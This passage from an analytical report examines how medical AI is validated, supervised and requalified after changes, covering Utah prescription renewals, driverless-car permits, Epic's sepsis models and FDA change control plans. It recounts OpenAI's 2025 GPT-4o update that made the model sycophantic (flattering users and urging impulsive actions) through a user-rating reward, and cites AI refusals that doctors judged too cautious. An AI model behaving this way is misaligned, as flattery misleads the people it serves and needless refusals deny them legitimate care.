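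Doctronic could itself change which requests the AI approves. Doctors thought that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The AI would then approve requests that it had previously left to doctors, and its clean approvals before the change would be little evidence of how well it handles them.

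The renewals are also probably not independent. Doctronic says many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the omission could affect all three renewals. Three renewals without problems from one healthy patient are also weaker evidence than three from different patients.

The reviewers matter just as much as the cases. If they catch a share s of serious errors, a clean record limits only the errors they can see:

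s × p ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(s × n).

A doctor who approves every renewal without reading it has an s of zero, so no number of cases would put an upper limit on the error rate. An attentive doctor can miss errors too. In Utah, the reviewers judged renewals from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites medical researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient wrongly reports that a recent blood test was normal, the AI and the doctor could make the same mistake, and the case would count as agreement.

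Agreement between doctors is also a limited standard. The state reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is encouraging for ordinary decisions. But when doctors disagree in several cases out of 100, their agreement rate cannot show that the AI makes serious errors in fewer than one case in 1,000.

One way to measure s is to plant errors. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. A hospital or regulator could mix 50 deliberately unsafe renewals into the doctors' queue and block them from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors caught 40, s would be about 0.8 for errors of that kind. Without such a test, few objections could mean either that the AI is good or that the doctors aren't checking closely.

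Sampling cases after supervision ends can miss serious errors or catch them too late. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them contain a serious error, and doctors review 5%. There is about a 60% chance that the 50 reviewed cases contain none of the ten errors. Sampling could reveal a pattern over several months, but by then most of the affected patients would already have taken the medicine.

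### California: separate permits for separate risks

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. A company therefore needs a separate permit to remove the safety driver, even after thousands of miles of successful testing with one. Companies that want to carry passengers in a commercial service also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

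To test driverless cars, the manufacturer has to certify that they can operate without a driver in specified conditions. It also needs a communication link with a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. To deploy the cars, it must submit evidence from its tests and certify that it considers them safe for public roads. The department can refuse an application, but the standard depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement.

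In 2025, the department proposed revised rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles before a light vehicle could move to the next stage. That distance is too short to establish much about deaths. If nobody died in 50,000 miles, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would be about one death per 17,000 miles, while American drivers cause roughly one per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A mileage minimum can expose common faults, but regulators also need evidence from less severe crashes, simulations and staged emergencies.

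The DMV can also require human supervision again by suspending permits, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe for public use and found that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

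This response was well designed in one respect, because the department could restore supervision without banning all testing. But it depended on the department learning what had happened, and it came after a serious injury. Since July 2026, California law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the department another source of evidence about less serious failures.

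### Human readiness levels as a partial repair

The human readiness levels that the Department of Defense has adopted come closest to a scale for the supervisor's side. They run from 1 to 9 alongside the technology levels and rate how well a system's design suits the people who work with it. The standard that defines them, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in 2021, describes the upper levels roughly as follows.

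| Human readiness level | What the team has done | The ward-alarm model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes with people in simulations of part of the task | Nurses respond to single warnings on a test screen |
| 6 | Demonstrated the mature human design in a realistic simulation or the real setting | Nurses work through a full simulated night shift |
| 7 | Tested it with representative users in the operational environment | Nurses use it on one ward |
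| 8 | Approved the design after testing the completed system in real operations | Ordinary staff use the finished release safely |
| 9 | Monitored people's performance across the full range of operations | The hospital tracks missed and ignored warnings in every season |

Human readiness levels can reveal a weakness that a technology level does not show. If the ward model is at technology level 8 but nurses have tried it only on a test screen, its human readiness level is 5. The hospital should not count on the nurses to catch the model's errors. The scale also gives a team a reason to measure workload, training and attention before treating a supervisor as a safeguard.

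The scale does not grade autonomy either. Removing the nurse gives other people new tasks. The emergency team has to handle calls that the nurse no longer filters, and someone has to notice when the model has stopped working. In Utah, a patient would have to recognise a bad renewal, and a pharmacist might be the last professional to see it. A team would need to reassess the human side for these roles.

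### When the supervisor is the problem

Keeping a person in charge is not always safer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If the doctors who reviewed the 250 clean cases caught only 46% or 20% of errors, the 1.2% limit would rise to about 2.6% or 6%.

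People can also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 92%. The cases included the relevant facts, which helps a model more than a real patient's incomplete account would. Still, a doctor who overruled the model in this experiment would often have made the answer worse.

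*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better and to hurt when the AI was. A supervisor who improved an early model's results could therefore reduce accuracy once the model performs better than the supervisor.

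The alternative to unsupervised AI may also be little or no care. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, all the young people with diabetes who were offered an autonomous AI eye examination at their clinic appointment completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination within six months. Clinicians do not always renew prescriptions carefully either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians who approve requests from a queue with limited review of recent tests, although it notes that national data are scarce. Doctronic's AI might well ask more questions than some of those clinicians.

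This is a good argument against treating supervision as safe by default, but it does not justify removing supervision without a test. It supports testing the system alone against both the system with a supervisor and the care that patients would otherwise receive. Average accuracy should not settle the comparison, because errors differ in severity. Suppose an AI alone makes four mistakes in 100 renewals. A supervising doctor corrects two of them but wrongly refuses five of the 96 good decisions, so the total rises to seven. If the two corrected mistakes would have put patients in hospital, and the five refusals each led only to a short video call, the doctor is still worth keeping.

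## Why a changing model does not keep its level

A hospital could test its ward-alarm model with and without nurses, then install an update it had not tested either way. The results would still be true of the old version, but not necessarily of the update. Long before machine learning, engineers who reused a part from an earlier spacecraft mission had to decide whether its test results still applied.

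### What has to stay the same

NASA's guidance lets a unit keep level 9 only if it is identical to the one that flew and operates in an identical configuration and environment. Olechowski and colleagues reproduce the start of the flowchart that assessors follow. If all three conditions hold, the unit is at level 9. If the unit and environment are identical but the configuration differs, it is at level 5. With U for the unit, C for its configuration and E for its environment, level 9 carries over from use 1 to use 2 only if

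U₂ = U₁, C₂ = C₁ and E₂ = E₁.

For the ward model, U is the weights and code, C is the settings, connected software and human roles, and E is the ward's patients, equipment and routines.

Software meets the first condition more easily than hardware does, because a copied file of weights is identical to the original, while two valves from one factory differ slightly. But retraining a model on newer records, even with the same training program, can produce one that makes mistakes on different patients. Lavin and colleagues point out that in deep reinforcement learning, even a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) can have a massive effect on performance.

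The third condition cannot hold strictly on a hospital ward, where the patients change every day. A handbook from Europe's space standards body, ECSS (2017), relaxes the condition to allow an environment that is the same or less severe. That works for heat or radiation, which engineers can measure and rank. A ward with older patients and fewer cancer cases is harder to rank against the last one. A hospital would have to set limits in advance, for instance on average age and the share of missing readings, and treat the environment as unchanged within them.

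### How far a changed system falls

Under NASA's handbook, a level 9 system that is reused drops to level 5, at least initially, if its architecture and environment have changed. Assessors can then raise it to level 6 or 7 if the new setting is close enough to the old one. The rule guards against the common mistake of treating a proven system as finished and leaving too little time to adapt it.

Lavin and colleagues send a changed component back to their level 7 or earlier, which they call a switchback. The component must then meet the requirements and pass the reviews again from that level onward.

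| What changed | NASA | ECSS | Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | The old assessment stays valid | 9, with regular reviews |
| The design or a part | 5 at first, possibly 6 or 7 later | No level until a new assessment, which can give 4 to 6 | 7 or earlier |
| The environment | 5 at first, possibly 6 or 7 later | 5 or 6, or at most 4 if the conditions for the critical tests changed too | No automatic return, but monitoring or a review can lead to one |

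NASA's rule is stricter because it covers a change of environment even if nobody has touched the system, and because it sends the system back further. After a return to NASA's level 5, the ward team would have to demonstrate a prototype again in a relevant environment, in this case a simulated shift with nurses. Lavin's levels 7 and 8 require software tests and a silent evaluation, but not a simulated shift. But Lavin and colleagues expect frequent small improvements, and a team that had to go back to level 5 after each one might stop reporting them.

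A NASA staff member told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether a vehicle at level 9 drops to a lower level when engineers replace a single component, or even part of one, with something less mature. NASA's written guidance implies that it does, and Olechowski and colleagues thought the existence of guidance would make the question fairly easy to settle. ECSS has a sensible criterion: a modified product falls below level 6 if the modification affects the technology behind its critical function. By this criterion, the ward alarm would probably stay at level 6 or above if its speaker got a new case, but it would always fall below level 6 if its model got new weights, because the model uses them to detect the patients at risk.

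The ECSS rule for software does not clearly cover new model weights. If developers modify the source code of a general-purpose product, it loses its level, and a new assessment would probably put it at 4 or 5. Changing the product's settings counts as "tailoring", which does not trigger that rule. A new file of weights can change every output without altering the code, so an assessor who reads the rule literally could classify it as tailoring.

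### New weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

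OpenAI had tested the update on maths, coding, conversation and safety, and had given it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The results generally looked good, and those users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

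The new weights came from several changes to training, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training teaches the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. A level 9 rating for "GPT-4o", based on its long record of use, would therefore have covered several different models. But sending the update back to Lavin's level 7 might not have helped, because the tests at levels 7 and 8 resemble those OpenAI ran, and requalification can find only the faults that someone has thought to test for.

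This evidence is one company's account of its own failure, written within a week, and it gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. It shows that a model can lose good behaviour between versions, but not how often that happens.

A model's behaviour can also change while its score stays the same. If the old and new ward models each catch 80 of 100 deteriorating patients, the new one could miss 20 patients whom the old one would have caught. If nurses have learned that the old model is poor at judging patients on heart drugs, they will keep watching those patients and may overlook the ones the new model misses. The team can measure the change by running both versions on the same stored records and counting the patients on whom they disagree.

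Medical guidance increasingly asks for full retesting. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every pre-deployment test after a team refines a model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) extends this to changes outside the model's weights, because changing an alarm threshold or how the software reads its inputs can alter what users see just as much. A threshold change is the easiest of these to analyse, because the ward team can apply the new threshold to stored scores and count the alarms it would have produced. The team cannot calculate from those scores how nurses would have responded.

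### New patients and routines

A model can lose its level without any change to its weights. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

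Epic and Singh's team tested the model differently, so the gap does not show that the model had decayed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a stricter definition and excluded scores the model gave after clinicians had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, so it was of little use to a clinician who had not yet done so.

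Other studies are better evidence about changes of environment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external tests of the same Epic model. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Under NASA's rule, each of these hospitals could count as a new environment, and a level earned elsewhere would not carry over. Level 9 requires successful operation, not just widespread use, though the number of hospitals using the model could easily have been mistaken for a level 9 record.

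The same hospital can also become a different environment over time. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and found significant shifts linked to patients' demographics, where they were admitted from, and changes in important laboratory tests. Its monitor does not need outcome data, so it can detect shifts before outcomes are available. But a monitor that uses only inputs detects changes in their distribution, P(x), and can miss a change in how they relate to outcomes, P(y|x). If the ward's patients had the same readings as last year but a new infection made those readings more dangerous, the monitor would not detect the change.

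### When a supplier replaces the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a regression formula with fixed coefficients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second combines many decision trees, uses a different definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's records. Both versions give patients a score from 0 to 100, so the change may look small to a nurse.

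*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four American health systems after they switched from version 1 of the model to version 2. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Before switching, all four health systems had adjusted version 2 using data from their own past patients.

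| Health system | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold, but scores are not interchangeable between versions or between hospitals. In the 2021 study, a score of 6 triggered an alert at Michigan. If the hospital had kept that threshold for version 2, it would have flagged at least as many patients without sepsis as a threshold of 14 does, which is about 17% of them. If it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Each hospital's model has its own weights and needs its own threshold, so a single readiness level for "Epic's sepsis model"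 would mean little.

The study has limits as evidence for version 2. It did not measure whether fewer patients died, and because every site had adjusted the model, it could not show how the model performs without local training. The researchers also followed the developer's recommendation to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a completed blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

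The four health systems knew that they were changing models, but users of an online service may not know when its model changes. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce the update prominently. A clinic whose staff used ChatGPT that week could have been using a new model without installing or approving anything. A hospital that relies on a readiness level therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version, or at least gives the hospital notice and time to test a replacement.

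### When users change the inputs

Successful use can corrupt the data for the next version. Suppose the ward model warns nurses about 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses respond and prevent 40 of those deteriorations. The records then show only 60 deteriorations, so 30% of the warnings appear correct when 50% were. If developers retrain the model on these records, it learns to treat the signs in the 40 rescued patients as harmless, and it may not warn nurses about the next patient who has them.

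Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so some alerts may have helped create the cases that made them look correct. It is somewhat reassuring that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, and that clinicians there were already used to alerts from version 1.

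At OpenAI, users' ratings went directly into training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like an agreeable answer today and regret following it a month later, but a thumbs-up cannot record that regret. OpenAI also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Tests chosen for the earlier uses would therefore have become less representative even if the model's weights had stayed the same.

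These changes are harder to notice once supervision ends. Departments normally find errors by auditing radiologists' reports, but there are none to audit when software reports X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore suggests that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the X-rays the software has classified as normal.

### Why a learned specification is harder to repair

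If a rule that calls a nurse when a patient's pulse stays above 130 misses too many patients, engineers can lower the limit to 120, knowing that the change will affect only patients whose pulse stays above 120 but not above 130. A learned model has no such limit to edit, so its developers have to change the examples, the labels or the reward and train it again, which can alter its output for any patient. Lavin and colleagues cite the principle "changing anything changes everything" from earlier work on machine learning systems.

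Epic's first model was in effect built to a specification that nobody would have written down: roughly, to predict the sepsis that hospitals billed for, at the time clinicians acted on it. Correcting this required new labels and a new model. OpenAI had a written specification that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its model learned from reward signals, and the specification had no effect where those signals conflicted with it.

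Change alone does not set learned systems apart. Engineers also update spacecraft software in flight, as they did with AEGIS, the Opportunity rover's rock-selection software, and at level 9 ECSS expects an organisation to have maintenance and upgrades in place. Upgrades still need testing, however, because ECSS withdraws the level from reused software when someone modifies its code. Changes to learned systems are also harder to trace. Engineers can usually tell which functions a code change affects, but large programs do surprise them, so this difference is one of degree. It matters most when updates are frequent.

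The same difficulty undermines the weakest-link rule, which works best when engineers can test the parts separately and trace a failure to one of them. In a learned model, several training changes affect a single set of weights. For k changes there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible combinations, or 15 for four changes. Testing each of the four alone covers only four of those combinations, so the combined model could still fail even if all four tests pass.

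A team needs to test only the combination it plans to release, and OpenAI did evaluate its combined model. But if that test reveals a fault, the team may have to train many of the other combinations to find the cause. NASA's handbook partly accounts for this problem by giving a lower level to parts that have never worked together as a unit, and engineers judge how much lower.

One part of a system can also hide a fault in another. In the recycling app that Lavin and colleagues describe, a model recognises an object in a photograph and the user then adds information. If the model gets slightly worse, the user's input may hide the decline until an unusual photograph makes the whole app fail. For the ward model, it seems safest to treat the weights, the input code and the nurses as one element and retest them together.

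### Stable performance and useful retraining

*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes a decline in performance over time as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, which leaves about 12 without it. The 91% depends on which models and datasets the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for medical products.

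Epic's second model also performed well outside the company, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems, similar to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three other sites. In Toronto, retraining a model when shifts were detected significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a locked model would have relied on outdated patterns.

These results are compatible with the return rules, because a readiness level records evidence rather than quality. A retrained model can be better than its predecessor and still have a lower level until someone tests it. *Validation is not enough* (2026) criticises developers and hospitals for treating one validation as lasting proof even though records, routines and treatments keep changing.

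However, a strict rule can delay a good update and leave patients exposed to the old model's errors in the meantime. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025. At the four sites they studied, 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 13–26% for version 2.

Retraining is not always the right response to a decline in performance. Both *High Time for Pathology AI* and *PRIME 2.0* recommend finding the cause first. For the kidney model in Toronto, converting the image files was enough to restore most of its accuracy.

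### When releases are faster than tests

Suppose a supplier releases a new ward model every 4 weeks, and the hospital needs 12 weeks to requalify each one through a test on stored records, a silent evaluation, a simulated shift and a short supervised trial. If the hospital always installs the latest release, it replaces each version 8 weeks before that version's tests could finish, so its test results never apply to the model in use.

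It could instead keep a tested version locked in service while it tests another. It starts with the release from week 0, finishes in week 12, and then begins testing the release that has just come out. With one test at a time,

share of releases tested = 4 / 12 = one in three.

| Policy | How often the model in service changes | Tested before use | Age of the model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always install the latest release | Every 4 weeks | No | 0–4 weeks |
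| Test one release at a time | Every 12 weeks | Yes | 12–24 weeks |
| Run three overlapping tests | Every 4 weeks | Yes | 12–16 weeks |
| Let the model learn every night | Every day | No | Under 1 day |

The second policy is workable but slow. If the week 4 release corrects a dangerous fault, testing of the correction starts in week 12 and the correction reaches patients in week 24, 20 weeks after its release. The hospital would need an emergency procedure, such as switching the model off or returning to an older tested version. The third policy shortens the delay to 12 weeks but triples the testing. Three models can run silently on the same patients, but nurses cannot easily take part in three trials at once.

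Frequent replacement also limits what the hospital can learn from ordinary use. At 20 warnings a day, a version that stays in service for 4 weeks produces 560 warnings. If none contains a serious error, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 190 on the serious error rate. Twelve weeks without a serious error would produce 1,680 warnings and lower that limit to 1 in 560. A version may therefore leave service before it has the record that level 9 requires.

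Automated tests can save some of the time. *AEGIS* (2026), a framework for medical AI unrelated to the rover software of the same name, checks successive versions of a sepsis model on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It rejects a version whose sensitivity falls below 0.65 and requires clinical review below 0.66. If 7% of those patients had sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, the two limits would be only about three patients apart, so chance could decide the result. Such a test also cannot replace the simulated shift.

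A model that keeps learning after a test is no longer the version that was tested. If the ward model updates its weights every night, a 12-week test covers 84 versions, and the hospital would then use the 85th. The average test result could be good even if the model got worse throughout the final month. The hospital could instead switch off learning and qualify one frozen copy, which would be a locked model.

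Otherwise, the hospital has to test the updating procedure instead of a version. It could run the procedure on several past years of records and check the worst model it produces at any point, not just the last one. Good results would support continued updating only while new patients resembled those in the records. The test would also miss nurses' reactions to the new models' warnings, which the old records could not include.

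## Approving changes before they are made

A regulator can approve in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to a model and which tests each new version must pass. The FDA calls the document that sets this out a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then release a version that follows the plan and passes its tests without waiting for the regulator to review it.

### The FDA's change control plan

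The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current edition, FDA (2025), keeps them. The last column of the table shows what a plan for the ward-alarm model might contain.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | The ward-alarm model |
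|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether every site gets the same version | Retraining on new records twice a year to reduce false alarms, with the same weights for every hospital |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users | Fewer false alarms than the original, with sensitivity at most 1 percentage point lower, on records from hospitals that supplied no training data |
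| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | Nurses would have fewer interruptions, but a quieter model might miss more patients on heart drugs |

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. A plan can cover better performance from retraining on new data, inputs from new equipment of the same type, or better results for a subgroup of the original patients. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Almost all of them must leave the device's approved uses unchanged.

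The test protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. A good protocol would limit these repeats, because each one gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck.

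The guidance is less demanding about users. It lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether testing on stored data is enough or people need to interact with the device, and whether users can decline an update. A manufacturer could presumably persuade the FDA that stored records are enough for the ward model, although those records would not show how nurses respond to a quieter alarm. A hospital that wants to run its own tests before each update would need to be able to decline or postpone it.

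An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA will generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What falls outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the ward-alarm model. Software in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets these conditions and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new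 application, because the plan contains no tests for it.

The other examples set similar limits. A manufacturer whose plan covers additional smartphones can extend a skin-lesion program to new phones with good enough cameras, but not to thermal cameras. It also needs a new application before it can offer the program to patients instead of doctors, because use by patients carries risks that the plan did not address. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan allows the type of change the manufacturer makes, but the change still falls outside the plan because the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

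Plans are already in use. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three of its main routes to market. This shows that the FDA accepts them for different kinds of device, but not how common they are. A recent example appears to be GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, which helps to plan radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) describes the product as self-updating, but that word can mislead because a plan may also cover updates that engineers train, check and release by hand.

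### How small losses add up

A model can get steadily worse under a plan if each version only has to be almost as good as the one before. If s₀ is the original sensitivity and m is the loss that each test allows, then after n updates the plan guarantees only

sₙ ≥ s₀ − n × m.

If the ward model starts at 80% and each update is allowed to lose 1 percentage point, ten updates can lower it to 70% without any of them failing a test. Drug researchers call the same problem in their field bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug is only required to be not much worse than the last one approved.

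Comparing every version with the original prevents this, because sensitivity can then never fall below s₀ − m, or 79%. But a fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If retraining raises the ward model's sensitivity to 90%, the next 11 updates could each lose 1 point and return it to 79%. Each update would pass both comparisons that the FDA names, with the original and with the last version. One question in the guidance refers more broadly to "previously validated versions", so a careful reviewer could ask for more comparisons.

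Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Once the ward model has reached 90%, no later version could fall below 89%. A candidate must also be better than each earlier version on at least one measure, such as sensitivity or specificity, and not much worse on any other. This requirement discourages changes that benefit only the manufacturer. Feng and colleagues note that companies have used pointless modifications to extend patents and make it hard for competitors to compare products.

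These limits assume that tests measure performance perfectly, but chance can make a bad version look good. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, and a manufacturer submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Feng and colleagues therefore set a budget for errors across many tests. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. If the manufacturer proposed one version at each point and divided the budget equally, each test could have an error rate of only about 1.3%. The manufacturer gets its budget back as old tests leave the window. Under a second policy, it can also increase its budget by showing that a new version is clearly better than the previous benchmark.

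Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions does not use more of the budget. The test starts with the oldest approved version, moves forward one version at a time, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated several ways of approving updates, running each 50 times with an allowed loss of 5 percentage points. The table shows the average sensitivity of the model in use.

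| Simulated updates | Never update | Compare with last version | Compare with first version | Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline, at the end | 78.8% | 71.5% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Improvement, then alternating decline and improvement, at the end | 69.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
| Retraining on a growing dataset, at the end | 57.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
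| Retraining on a growing dataset, average over the whole period | 57.4% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Any two consecutive updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off, and the policy that compared candidates only with the last version approved about nine of them. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by roughly 7 points.

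Comparing updates with the first version failed in the second simulation. The first version was weak, so almost any update could beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains. The policy with an error budget did well in both cases. It was somewhat slower to adopt improvements in the third simulation, but it ended within a point of the others.

The simulations show how approval rules can fail, but not how often real products decline. The models were artificial, and Feng and colleagues judged them by their accuracy rather than by what happened to patients. Most of the simulations also assumed that the patient population stayed the same. In one where it changed, the ranking of versions kept shifting, so a bad update could look good when it was tested. The policy with an error budget did worse there than leaving the original model unchanged. Its sensitivity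 was about 63% at the end, compared with 77% for the original model, and averaged 69% over the whole period, compared with 71%.

A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the original error control depends on stable data and investigates policies meant to tolerate shifts in the data. Until such policies have a track record with real products, a manufacturer should at least check that the ranking of its versions is fairly stable before relying on an error budget.

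American law partly guards against creep between products for devices that take the 510(k) route. When a company compares its new device with an existing one that has a change control plan, it must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. However, it can use a modified version once the FDA has cleared that version in a later application, so the basis for comparison can still change.

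### European and international rules

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to changes in high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. A provider must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

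A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if the hospital retrained the ward model on its own records without the manufacturer's involvement.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Device manufacturers do not have to follow the rules yet, but Europe's existing medical device law already controls significant changes to products.

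The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from several countries. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, dated 7 April 2026, covers a device from planning to retirement. The draft treats change control plans as an option where national law allows them, and applies them to two kinds of local change. Customisation means choosing among settings the manufacturer has already validated, and localisation means retraining the model on a site's own data. Localisation is riskier because each hospital has a different model, so good results at one are weaker evidence of how the next hospital's model will perform.

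| | FDA plan | EU AI Act | IMDRF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once authorised | Binding, but not yet for medical devices | None |
| What can change without a new review | Changes in the plan that pass its tests | Changes determined and documented at the first assessment | Each country decides |
| Which earlier version to compare with | The original and the last version | Not specified | Not specified |
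| When approval ends | No fixed date | Certificates last at most five years for AI in medical devices | No fixed date |

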